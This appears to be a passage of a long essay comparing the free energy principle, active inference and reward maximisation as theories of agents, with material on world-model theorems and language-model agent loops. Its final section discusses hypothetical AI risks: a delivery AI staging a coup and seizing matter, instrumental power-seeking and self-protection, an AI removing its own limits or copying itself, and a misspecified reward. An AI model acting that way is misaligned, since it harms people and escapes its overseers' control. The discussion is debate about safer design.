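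An organism that can't compute the surprise directly can therefore approximate it by adjusting q until F stops falling. This saves work only if q has a simple form, because averaging over a billion states is as hard as summing over them. In practice the theory restricts q to simple forms, and some of its more distinctive predictions come from that restriction.

### Goals as expectations

The animal's surprise stays at 0.693 when it changes its belief. It can reduce that surprise only by acting so that it senses something else. Active inference treats perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy. In perception, an organism revises its beliefs to fit what it observes, and it can also act to make its observations fit its beliefs. A goal is then an observation that is probable under the organism's model. A hungry animal "expects" to be fed, finds that it isn't, and acts until it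 is.

In the same sense, a thermostat set to 20 °C "expects" 20 degrees. Suppose that no reading can shake this expectation, and that the device's model allows for sensor noise with a variance of v (the average squared size of the noise). Writing T for the reading, since p now means probability, and leaving out a constant, we get

F = (T − 20)² / 2v

The device can't revise the 20, so it can lower F only by changing T. The slope of F is (T − 20)/v. If the device adjusts its heating, o, so as to move down that slope, then

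rate of change of o = (20 − T)/v

This is a control loop. The error is 20 − T and the gain is 1/v, so dividing the assumed noise variance v by four makes the device change its heating four times as fast. Because the heating keeps rising while the room is too cold, the loop accumulates error, as one of the engineers' extra terms does. If the room would be at −10 without heating, the loop settles at exactly 20, whereas the earlier thermostat with a gain of 100 stopped at 19.7.

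Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derived PID control, the engineers' full three-term controller, in much the same way. The set point becomes a very firm prior expectation, and the three gains become the controller's confidence in its readings of the variable, its rate of change and its acceleration. In their simulation of a cruise control set to 10 kilometres an hour, the car returns to that speed after a wind starts, although the controller's model does not include wind.

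When the expectation is less firm, what an agent wants can distort what it perceives. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated agent on a line with a heat source at one point. The agent starts where the temperature is 20 and wants 4. In its model, which is false, temperatures drift towards 4 on their own. At first the agent can't move. It trusts its senses and its model equally, so its estimate of the temperature settles somewhere between 4 and 20, and it underestimates the heat because it wants to be cooler. Once it can move, it travels to where the temperature really is 4, and its senses and model no longer conflict.

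To choose a direction, the agent needs to know how its movement will change the temperature. Buckley and colleagues hard-wired this knowledge into the agent. That is a small assumption in a world with one dimension and one source of heat, but for the hungry person deciding between the shop and dinner at nine, knowing what each action would lead to is most of the problem.

Friston's theory closely resembles Powers's. *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the two are fundamentally the same, since both describe action as closing the gap between what one senses and a value that Powers calls a reference and Friston calls an expectation. Friston also assigns each signal a degree of confidence, which gives a reason why a loop's gain is high or low, whereas Powers's equations take the gain as given.

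### Whether this helps anyone understand a thermostat

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), Byrnes argues that it is easier to think about a feedback loop as a feedback loop than in terms of the free energy principle. He illustrates this with a quiz about a thermostat. What happens if its mechanism is a little sticky? What if two thermostats share one heater, and it runs only when both call for heat, or when either does? What if the heater can come on only once an hour?

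The ordinary description of a thermostat lets us predict its behaviour quickly. A sticky mechanism switches late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. If two thermostats control the heater, one set to 18 degrees and the other to 22, the room stays near 18 when both must call for heat and near 22 when either can turn the heater on. If the heater can start only once an hour, the room may get cold before the next start.

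Thinking in expectations is harder. One thermostat expects 18 degrees and the other expects 22. Adding their free energies, with equal confidence in each, gives a total that is lowest at 20, which is not the target temperature of either wiring. Someone could write a generative model that matches each wiring, but they would probably first work out what the heater does and then fit the model to that. Byrnes bets that even the people who proved the equivalence would answer his quiz by thinking about control in the normal way.

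He also objects to the word "prediction". A weather-forecasting computer produces a signal that someone has optimised to match a different, later signal, whereas a thermostat does not. If we say that both are predicting, Byrnes argues, it becomes easy to overlook that the human cortex, unlike a thermostat, can build detailed models of the world and consult them when making plans.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, published online in March 2023, responds to the quiz without answering it, arguing that control theory suits systems that engineers design but gives a very incomplete picture of brains and trained neural networks, which grow or learn. On this view, free energy is valuable because it gives us a common vocabulary for agents whose inner workings we don't know, in which goals are beliefs about the future, whatever the agent is made of. Byrnes had described a lizard that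 moves between warm and cool spots because a reward-learning algorithm runs in its brain. The reply points out that nobody has shown this, and that we should choose between reward learning and active inference by seeing which better predicts the lizard's behaviour. It also criticises Byrnes for never defining explicit and implicit prediction, although his description of the weather computer comes close to defining explicit prediction.

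Byrnes has the stronger argument about the thermostat, because the translation answers no question that the ordinary description leaves open. Baltieri and Buckley offer a better defence than the reply does. If gains are degrees of confidence, a controller can tune them the way it does everything else, by lowering free energy. Their simulated cruise control did this and then countered the wind faster. However, its speed also became more variable, it reacted more to noise in its readings, and the experimenters had to decide when to stop the tuning. They could also adjust how the car responds to a new target speed without changing how it responds to wind, which engineers find hard to do with a standard controller. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, suggests that engineers could use the equivalence to build more of what they know about a system into its controller. These are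 real advantages for someone designing a loop, but they help less with finding out how an animal's loops work.

Byrnes also doubts that perception and action run on a single algorithm. An animal whose prediction fails can sense what it should have predicted, but after a failed action it has to experiment to find out what would have worked. Acting looks as easy as perceiving in the simulation by Buckley and colleagues because the effects of the agent's movements are already built into it. Friston proposes that the brain predicts how a limb will feel once it has moved, and reflexes then move it. That may be enough for lifting an arm, but no reflex can fulfil the prediction that there will be milk in the fridge. The reply to Byrnes is that we perceive in order to act, so researchers should study the two together as well as apart. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how an animal learns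 which action to take.

### The principle, active inference and predictive coding

People often run together three claims under the name of free energy, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The free energy principle is a mathematical result about a class of physical systems. When the mathematician Lancelot Da Costa began working with Friston, he thought it was a physicist's intuition without a rigorous foundation, and he set out to supply one. Da Costa's *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023) presents a version he developed with Friston, Thomas Parr and others. It starts from an equation of motion for a system subject to random influences, in which a boundary of sensory and active states separates an organism from its surroundings. The boundary is a Markov blanket, which means that once its state is known, the inside carries no further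 information about the outside. Under these conditions, the most likely paths of the organism's internal and active states minimise free energy, whether or not anything inside the organism calculates it. No experiment could refute the mathematics, but one can ask whether a given animal meets its conditions.

Active inference is a theory of how agents choose actions. An agent has beliefs about the future, including the observations it prefers, and picks the actions with the lowest average free energy across possible outcomes. Supporters disagree about whether this theory follows from the free energy principle. Da Costa derives it for organisms whose behaviour is nearly free of random noise. The reply to Byrnes defends both ideas but calls the step from one to the other unconvincing. It argues that the principle concerns beliefs about the present and doesn't explain where goals come from, so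 active inference is better seen as "merely inspired by" the principle.

Predictive coding is the hypothesis that higher areas of the cortex send predictions down to lower ones, and the lower areas send back only the errors. Suppose the signal from the eye suggests that a line is tilted by 10 degrees, and a higher area predicts 20. If the brain gives both equal weight, the estimate with the lowest free energy is 15 degrees. If the visual signal has a quarter of the prediction's variance, it gets four times the weight and the estimate is 12.

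Deriving predictive coding from the free energy principle requires several further assumptions, which Gershman (2019) lists in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* The brain's model must have levels, with causes at each level producing those below. Its beliefs must be bell-shaped probability distributions that treat the unknowns as independent of one another. It must replace the true free energy with a simpler curve around its best guess, and improve that guess by small steps downhill. If neuroscientists found that the cortex doesn't send errors upwards, they could reject any of these assumptions and keep the principle. Conversely, Byrnes thinks it true and important that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but he rejects free energy as a theory of the whole brain.

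### What free energy predicts that Bayes does not

Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard, asked what free energy adds to the older Bayesian brain hypothesis, which holds that brains revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. It adds nothing for an animal that only observes, as long as q can take any form. In the food example, free energy was lowest at a belief of 0.8, which is also what Bayes' rule gave, so no experiment on that animal could tell the two theories apart.

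They can differ when the theory restricts q, commonly by treating unknowns as independent. Someone guessing a stranger's height and weight should link the two guesses, because tall people tend to be heavier, but an independent q leaves out the link. If the correct beliefs are bell-shaped and have a correlation of 0.8, the restricted version makes each margin of error 0.6 times as wide as it should be, so the guesser is overconfident. A similar restriction can make beliefs depend on the order in which evidence arrives, and Gershman cites studies that found errors of this kind in people. But the restricted version is hard to test because it often comes close to the right answer. A Bayesian who accepts that brains take shortcuts could also adopt the same restriction without mentioning the free energy principle.

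More differences appear when the animal can act. Gershman shows that, if the animal's beliefs are accurate, the quantity that active inference minimises is

expected free energy = average surprise of the next observation − expected information gain

The information gain is how far the observation is expected to shift the animal's beliefs. Suppose the animal by the rock can sniff, look behind the rock or shut its eyes. Sniffing has an average surprise of 0.693 and an information gain of 0.193, which leaves an expected free energy of 0.5. Looking settles the question, so its information gain equals its average surprise of 0.693, and its expected free energy is 0. Shutting its eyes brings no surprise and no information, so its expected free energy is also 0.

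A purely curious animal would rather look than sniff, and rather sniff than do nothing. An animal that minimised expected free energy in this form would be indifferent between looking and shutting its eyes, and would avoid sniffing. Gershman describes this dislike of unpredictable results as a kind of risk-aversion that pure curiosity lacks, so it is a distinctive prediction. He adds that the two policies are equivalent when the action fully determines what the animal observes. But an observation that is certain in advance can't teach the animal anything, so this equivalence is trivial.

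Many papers on active inference go further and let the probabilities in the surprise term represent preferences. Each observation's value is then the natural logarithm of its probability, so an outcome ten times as probable as another is worth 2.3 units more. This sounds odd because probable things can be bad. In Gershman's example, someone born into poverty is very likely to go without basic goods. The usual justification is that ancestors who spent much of their time in bad states left fewer descendants, so we have inherited a kind of belief that bad states are rare.

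If preferences and probabilities coincide, active inference is largely ordinary decision theory in a different notation. Ordinary decision theory also explains why people seek information, since anyone who plans several steps ahead has a reason to find things out first. The two theories make different predictions when people expect something they don't want, as when a person in poverty expects to go hungry. A theory that uses one number for both expectation and preference has to explain which of them guides the person's behaviour, but free energy theorists typically assume that they match.

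### The dark room

The best-known objection to the free energy principle is that if organisms avoided surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay in it, which they don't. An animal that is as happy to shut its eyes as to look raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

Friston answers that surprise depends on how improbable sights and sounds are under a creature's own model, so a dark room can be surprising even though it offers little variety. People expect light, food and company, so a week in the dark would be very surprising to them. Animals that live in caves have models suited to caves, so the dark surprises them less.

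A worked example supports his point. Suppose that the animal by the rock has preferences that give a probability of 0.9 to seeing food, 0.09 to seeing bare ground and 0.01 to darkness. Looking has an expected free energy of 0.56 and shutting its eyes has 4.6, so the animal looks. If the preferences instead give 0.9 to darkness, 0.09 to food and 0.01 to bare ground, looking scores 2.8 and shutting its eyes scores 0.1, so the animal stays in the dark. The principle is the same in both cases, so the change in behaviour comes from the preferences, which the principle does not supply.

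The main complaint of Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the 2012 conversation, was that almost any behaviour reduces surprise if modellers can choose the probabilities freely. He imagined four camera robots at a football ground, all built to reduce surprise, when a pink blob appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot has a model of solid objects and light, and it crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second has a model in which blobs are normal, so it does nothing. The third has a model that predicts texture, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. The fourth has a model of football, so it recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

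Friston replied that the choice is constrained, because natural selection keeps the models that work. He said that for any environment, a single model has the lowest average free energy, so the principle identifies the best inhabitant. Clark objected that a wood is home to many species, each adapted in its own way, and that it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be the best. Friston answered that anyone who could measure what the woodland animals sense could rank them by their average surprise. Clark admired how the principle unifies perception, action and evolution, but he suspected that historical accident and culture produced much of the human mind, and that researchers would have to discover those parts by other means.

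Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection with behaviour that is harder to explain as a search for food or safety. People dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes they seek out surprise for its own sake. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, replied that an agent which minimises prediction error over the long term will be curious, and so will leave the dark room. This reply works for the animal by the rock if it has no preference among observations, because its options then differ only in information gain, so it looks. It works less well for someone riding the same rollercoaster for the tenth time, who has little left to learn from it.

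Others have replied that people are optimists who predict full bellies and good company, and act to make those predictions true. Sun and Firestone discuss this reply in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, and *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* finds a flaw in it from a free energy perspective. An animal that prefers the dark also acts to make its predictions true, so optimism in this sense can't explain why anyone leaves the dark.

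A modeller can always assume that the rollercoaster rider expects thrills, so that the ride reduces surprise. But if the ride is the only evidence for that expectation, the expectation can't explain the ride. The modeller would need to find independent evidence of it first, perhaps in how restless the rider gets on a quiet weekend, and then use the expectation to predict how soon they go back.

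## The case for reward maximisation as a general model of artificial intelligence

Active inference often uses one number both for what an agent expects and for what it wants. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error, separates them. A designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward over time. In this model, someone born into poverty can expect to go hungry and still give hunger a low reward.

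Four researchers at the AI company DeepMind made the boldest claim for this scheme in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). They proposed that perception, language, social skill and the other abilities that make up intelligence all serve the single goal of maximising reward. They also conjectured that an agent that learns well by trial and error would acquire most of these abilities in a rich enough world.

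### The agent, the environment and the reward

The scheme divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time t the agent receives an observation, O_t. It chooses an action, A_t, on the basis of its history, H_t, which is the record of everything it has observed and done so far:

A_t = α(H_t)

The environment then produces the next observation, which can depend on the history, the action and chance, η_t:

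O_(t+1) = ε(H_t, A_t, η_t)

At each step, the agent receives observations, including a single number called the reward, R_t. A squirrel's brain counts as an agent, and its environment includes the squirrel's own paws and eyes.

What the agent maximises is a total over many steps. Designers often discount later rewards, so that the total is

G = R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …

with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose that a hungry person can eat a sandwich now, which is worth 5, or save their appetite for a dinner in four hours, which is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 an hour, the dinner is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.6 at present, and the person waits. If γ is 0.8, it is worth 4.1, and the person eats the sandwich.

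A thermostat set to 20 °C can also be described as maximising reward. If T is the room temperature in °C, the reward could be −(T − 20)², which is highest when T is 20. But this reward only ranks the results, and doesn't specify how much heating to produce for each degree of error, as the thermostat's rule does.

Silver and colleagues argue that maximising a simple reward in a complex world can require many abilities. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness might need to understand enough language to work out from a conversation that a mess is coming. Even an agent that earned +1 for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

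Silver and colleagues think that reward maximisation explains abilities better than studying each one separately. A researcher who studies crocodile recognition on its own can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but the reward explains why the animal needs to. Biologists could already explain that by natural selection, and Silver and colleagues accept that reproductive success is one possible reward. They add that a single goal also explains how the abilities fit together, since an animal needs to see the crocodile in time to run.

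"Reward is Enough" hypothesises that the same abilities should emerge from many ordinary rewards that nobody designed to produce them. This claim is much stronger than the point that one can always invent a reward to match a given behaviour. The paper's best evidence is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all of these skills together, found new openings, and learned chess by the same method.

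### From games to experience

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledged that agents of this kind had not moved from closed problems like Go to open-ended ones, which have many possible rewards, none of which seems well defined. Language models had become far more general by learning from human text. But Silver and Sutton argued that imitation can't take a system far beyond what people already know, and that the next advances would come from agents that learn from their own experience.

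Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. This thousandfold increase shows how far experience can take a program once it has started, but not that AlphaProof could have started without the human proofs.

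Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over months or years rather than in short conversations, and to get rewards from the effects of their actions. At present, a human expert may read a model's cake recipe and judge it good or bad. In their proposal, somebody would bake the cake and report how it tasted. That report could reward a recipe that no expert would have chosen, because the model would no longer be limited to ideas that an expert can appreciate in advance.

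They also modified the claim about a single reward. They still thought that pursuing one signal well enough might produce broad intelligence, but an agent devoted to one signal would be hard to direct towards whatever its user wanted. They therefore suggested a neural network that turns the user's wishes into a reward. If a user wanted to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, then adjust the mixture when the user is dissatisfied. This is a sensible design, but the network has to interpret what people mean by "fitness" before the agent can start maximising it, so producing the reward already requires some of the intelligence that was supposed to result from it.

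Both men have since founded companies on these ideas. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Ineffable at $5 billion by September 2026 and that it plans to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep correcting its approximations.

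### What the reward leaves open

Silver and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis does not specify the nature of the agent. But two agents with the same reward in the same world can differ greatly in what they learn. Suppose a lock has 20 switches, and an agent earns a reward only when all 20 are in the right position. An agent that guesses at random will need about a million attempts on average, since there are 2²⁰ combinations. If the lock clicks whenever a switch moves into the right position, an agent that listens can try the switches one at a time and open it in about 20 steps. The clicks earn no reward, and an agent that ignores them and guesses at random will still need about a million attempts.

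In reply to such worries, Silver and colleagues pointed out that a good agent can learn from everything it observes, not only the reward. It can predict what happens next, estimate how much reward each situation is likely to lead to, and watch other agents. But then it is those methods that explain how the agent learns so quickly. Silver and colleagues offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and granted that one could build worlds in which learning fails. They also granted that some knowledge has to come before any learning, since a newborn gazelle, for example, can't find out by trial and error that it should run from lions.

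AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical description of what the best possible agent would do. It treats every computable world and every computable reward function as a hypothesis, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets a higher average reward across all these worlds under the same weights, though others may beat it in particular worlds. No computer could run AIXI, because the calculation is not computable. It sets an upper limit on intelligence but doesn't show how a squirrel or a program could approach it.

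In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), the data scientist Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objected that its supporters mostly show that known abilities are consistent with it. This objection fits the squirrel example but applies less to AlphaZero, which could have failed to learn endgames from a reward for winning.

### Tasks that a simple reward cannot express

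Sutton had earlier proposed the reward hypothesis, a separate claim that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. The hypothesis is about whether a designer can state a task as a reward, not which abilities the reward will produce.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested this claim for the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the agent's current situation and what it does there. In their setup, a designer, Alice, wants to use reward to convey a task to a learner, Bob. They found that Alice can't convey some simple tasks this way. For example, she can't reward Bob for picking any direction on a grid and always moving that way if the reward depends only on where he is and which way he moves.

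A smaller example shows why. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall, presses button A or B in each, and should press different buttons in the two rooms. A and B earn rewards of a and b in the kitchen, and c and d in the hall. The two acceptable routines earn a + d and b + c per round, and the two unacceptable ones earn a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so no choice of rewards can make both acceptable routines earn more than both unacceptable ones.

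Abel and colleagues generated batches of 200 random tasks in worlds with a handful of states and actions, and nearly every batch included some that no reward could express. They also found an efficient procedure for constructing a suitable reward or determining that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds but no single reward that works in all of them, so Alice may need to know exactly which world Bob will be working in.

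The robot's problem is easy to solve by letting it remember the last button it pressed. That memory becomes part of its situation, so Alice can reward any press that differs from the one before. What counts as a simple reward therefore depends on how somebody describes the agent's situation, and a description that makes the task expressible may already include much of what the agent needs to keep track of.

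Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can capture. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and proved that a reward of the usual kind exists if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. For any three options, there must be some gamble between the best and the worst that it likes as much as the middle one. Under the fourth axiom, independence, an agent that prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.

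The fifth axiom is new, and concerns time. If u is the value of a history, t is one experience and h is whatever follows it, the axiom ensures that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r is the reward and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. An earlier experience can therefore shrink the difference between two futures but never reverse it. The robot with two buttons breaks this rule, because after A it should prefer B and after B it should prefer A.

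More practical goals break the other axioms. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as it can without using more energy than it gains on average. A fast trip earns 10 and drains one unit, a slow trip earns 4 and drains nothing, and a stop at the charger earns nothing and restores one unit. Between the two trips, the taxi must choose the slow one. But if a coin toss decides whether the taxi makes its chosen trip or stops at the charger, both plans are within the limit, and the fast trip is better because it earns 5 on average instead of 2. The taxi's preference has reversed, which the independence axiom forbids. A taxi that accepts no added risk of a crash to save time breaks the rule about break-even gambles.

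One response is to use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of rewards can always pick out a given set of acceptable behaviours, provided the behaviours involve no randomness. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and his co-authors, also favours a separate number for each objective. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) agrees that a single number can't match the complexity of human rewards, but notes that rewards with several parts are hard to design and create other problems. According to Bowling and colleagues, the extra freedom requires breaking at least one axiom. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether one thinks the cautious taxi is irrational.

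These results limit the reward hypothesis more than the claim that reward is enough. Silver and colleagues need only some reward that produces intelligence in a rich world, not a reward for every goal. Their environment can also respond to the whole history, so it could reward the robot for pressing different buttons. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms are sufficient if the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. But the agent, or whoever gives the reward, may then have to remember all of it.

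### What a capable agent must know

The squirrel example relies on the claim that a squirrel must remember where it put its nuts to keep itself fed. This is presumably true, but Silver and colleagues did not prove it or any similar claim. Other researchers have proved that successful agents need one particular thing, a model of the world around them.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the best-known result in 1970, in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They considered a regulator that responds to the states of a system so as to make the outcome vary as little as possible. Suppose that on cold days a regulator sometimes heats a room to 20 degrees and sometimes to 22. The temperature would vary less if the regulator always used the heater setting that gives the more common result. Conant and Ashby proved in general that the simplest of the best regulators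 always does the same thing in the same state.

The theorem proves less than its title suggests. A "model" here is only a rule that assigns an action to each state of the system, and it needn't predict anything. If one heater setting gave the right temperature in all weather, the simplest regulator would keep the heater on that setting, and it would still count as a model. The theorem also excludes an ordinary thermostat, which doesn't measure the weather and always leaves a small error in the temperature.

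Jonathan Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in *General agents need world models* (2025). They considered agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals with several steps, and that succeed nearly as often as the best possible agent. They showed that anyone who can set such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out how the world responds to its actions.

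Suppose a lever sometimes delivers a food pellet. A researcher tells an agent to press it 100 times and to choose one of two targets, either more than k pellets or at most k. The agent has to commit to a target with its first move. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. If it switches when k reaches 30, the lever must deliver a pellet about 30 per cent of the time. The researcher has learned this without touching the lever, so the information must have been in the agent. Longer tasks and better agents give more accurate estimates.

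The proof applies when the world has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and the agent can observe it fully and get from any state to any other. Later work has extended the result to agents that see only part of their world. An agent whose goals concern only its next step doesn't need such a model, and neither does a thermostat, which has only one goal.

Supporters of general models hope for this kind of result because it holds for any agent with the required range, whatever its design. It rules out building an agent with that range that knows nothing about how its world works. But it leaves open how the agent learned this knowledge, how it stores it, and whether it uses anything like a map when it decides, so two agents could pass the same tests with quite different internal mechanisms.

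### Measuring and building goal-directed agents

If goals are central to intelligence, it would help to measure how far a system pursues one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott, James Fox and colleagues, proposes a method. It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. A thermostat that always heats a cold room and never heats a warm one would score very highly for the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. The measure therefore separates having a goal from being intelligent, which people tend to conflate in everyday language.

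A different question is whether language models make full use of their abilities when someone gives them a goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), with tasks such as building towers from blocks whose heights the model could measure only roughly. They first tested the parts of the task separately, including measuring and planning, and used the results to estimate how well each model could do on the whole task. For example, a model that can measure accurately but stops after one rough reading isn't using its full ability. Most models fell short of their estimates, and encouraging instructions made only a moderate difference. Each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that it reflects a real property of the model and not just noise.

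These results make it harder to describe a language model as a maximiser. One can describe a model that stops early as maximising some other reward, perhaps one that includes a penalty for effort, but that description would be useful only if it also predicted where the model stops on new tasks.

Researchers have also used general theories to build agents. Da Costa hoped that the free energy principle would lead to safe, robust artificial agents whose decisions people can explain. A prominent attempt is AXIOM, which Conor Heins and colleagues presented in 2025. It plays simple video games by active inference, choosing actions both for the reward it expects and for what it expects to learn from them. The team tested it on ten games of their own design, with 10,000 steps of play in each, far fewer than such programs usually need. They reported that AXIOM earned at least about as much reward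 as either of two strong reinforcement learning programs, DreamerV3 and BBF, while using a much smaller model.

AXIOM shows that active inference can produce a working agent that learns quickly. But it also starts with the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects, which mostly move in simple ways and only occasionally affect one another. This assumption is very useful in a simple video game, and the other two programs had to learn it from the pixels. To find out how much active inference contributed, someone would have to give a reinforcement learning program the same assumption and repeat the comparison.

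### A language model in a loop

Programmers often describe an AI agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop until it meets a goal. If a person asks for a bug fix, for example, the model might output a command to open a file. An ordinary program runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then generates another command. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is done or the loop reaches a limit.

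This loop closely resembles Miller, Galanter and Pribram's cycle of test, operate, test and exit. But a thermostat's comparator is a simple, easily identified part, while here the language model has to determine whether the bug is gone. The model also does the planning and the repair, while the loop passes text back and forth.

*SWE-agent* (2024), by John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues, tested how much a language model and the software around it each contribute by changing one and keeping the other. It used 300 real problems from public software projects. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model of the time, solved fewer than 3 per cent when it received some relevant files and had to write its repair in a single attempt. In a loop with an ordinary command line, it solved 11 per cent. This rose to 18 per cent with commands designed for a language model, including an editor that immediately rejected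 changes with faulty syntax. Claude 3 Opus, another leading model, solved 13 per cent with the same commands.

So the loop and the quality of its feedback both mattered a great deal. Changing the model made a smaller difference in this experiment, but the two models were of similar strength. The same research group later ran many models on a different set of 500 problems, using one bare loop of about a hundred lines of code with no special commands. A version of GPT-4o from late 2024 solved about a fifth of them, and the best models of mid-2025 solved about two thirds. Some of the newer models may have been trained on the problems, since the projects are public. Still, the loop can't explain the improvement, because every model used the same one.

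The loop explains some otherwise puzzling behaviour, such as why an agent recovers from a mistake that the same model would have left in a single answer. It also suggests what to check when an agent fails, such as whether an error message reached the model. The loop's hundred lines of code don't explain how the agent thinks of a repair, because that depends on the trained model.

Reinforcement learning now plays a larger part in training models. Silver and Sutton note that models first learned to use tools mainly from human examples, and that developers have increasingly trained them on the results of running their code. A reward for code that works may explain why a model persists until the tests pass. It explains less about how the model knows the programming language, which it could have learned from human text before receiving any reward.

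### Whether set points would make artificial intelligence safer

Slime Mold Time Mold think the choice between a control loop and a reward has serious practical consequences. In April 2025 they argued that reward maximisers are inherently dangerous, and that anyone who insists on building an artificial intelligence should build it out of governors, as people are.

One of their objections is that designers rarely reward exactly what they want. In one experiment, a designer who wanted fast-moving creatures rewarded high speed, and the program produced very tall creatures that fell over. Their more important objection is that a maximiser never has enough reward. If the US Postal Service built an AI that earned a reward for every package it delivered, the AI would always keep trying to deliver more, by any means that counted as delivery, and they think this would probably destroy humanity. A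 creature made of governors tries to bring its errors to zero and can then stop, just as people on a beach in Tahiti with a cold drink are mostly content to stay there.

They also argue that every intelligence we know of is of the second sort, so there is no proof that an intelligent maximiser is possible. This argument depends on their own theory of people being correct. A supporter of *Reward is enough* would describe the same people as maximising reward, and many neuroscientists think the brain computes something like a reward.

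Byrnes replied that the difference between maximising and minimising is largely irrelevant, because maximising any quantity is the same as minimising its negative. For example, the thermostat with the reward −(T − 20)² is a reward maximiser, but its reward can't increase once the room is at 20. AlphaZero's reward can't exceed +1 for a game, however well it plays. Slime Mold Time Mold is worried about rewards with no upper limit, which a designer can avoid without giving up rewards altogether.

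A set point doesn't guarantee a limit. Slime Mold Time Mold warn against governors that control a rate of growth. A greenhouse AI that had to double the number of plants every week, starting from one, would need more than four quadrillion after a year. They also admit that an AI built to minimise delivery times might stage a coup to stop anyone from posting packages, although they expect it to rest afterwards. One of their readers asked why it wouldn't go on to seize as much matter as possible, to make sure nobody ever posted a package again.

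The reader's question is hard to answer if the AI can plan. A thermostat set to 20 degrees stops heating at that temperature because it responds only to the present temperature. An agent that also cares about future errors can always make them a little less likely by gaining more power or protecting itself. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same things, such as money, influence and survival. The governors in *The Mind in the Wheel* also predict errors, so, unlike a thermostat, they could have reason to seek these things too.

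Slime Mold Time Mold answer that people, dogs and squid don't spend their spare time gathering power, and that people often watch television instead. Byrnes responds with a story about Joe, an energetic start-up founder. A mob boss credibly threatens to murder Joe's two children in exactly ten years. Joe will now save money for guards, befriend the police chief, look after his health, and avoid anything that might make him care less, including Buddhist enlightenment. He has the same kind of brain as everyone else, and the only change is that he has a strong reason to care about a distant future. Byrnes thinks most people don't pursue power like this because their social and moral drives make them want to follow norms and fit in, and because they are often lazy.

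That suggests building a lazy AI, which would accept a decent solar cell design instead of taking over laboratories to find a slightly better one. Byrnes sees two problems. Somebody else will build a tireless AI because it makes more money, and a lazy AI might remove its own laziness, or make a copy without it, since that takes little effort and gives slightly better results. The second problem depends on how the designers made the AI lazy. It can arise if the AI always prefers a better solar cell but is averse to effort, but not if the AI has no preference for better results beyond a certain point, because then it has no reason to remove the limit.

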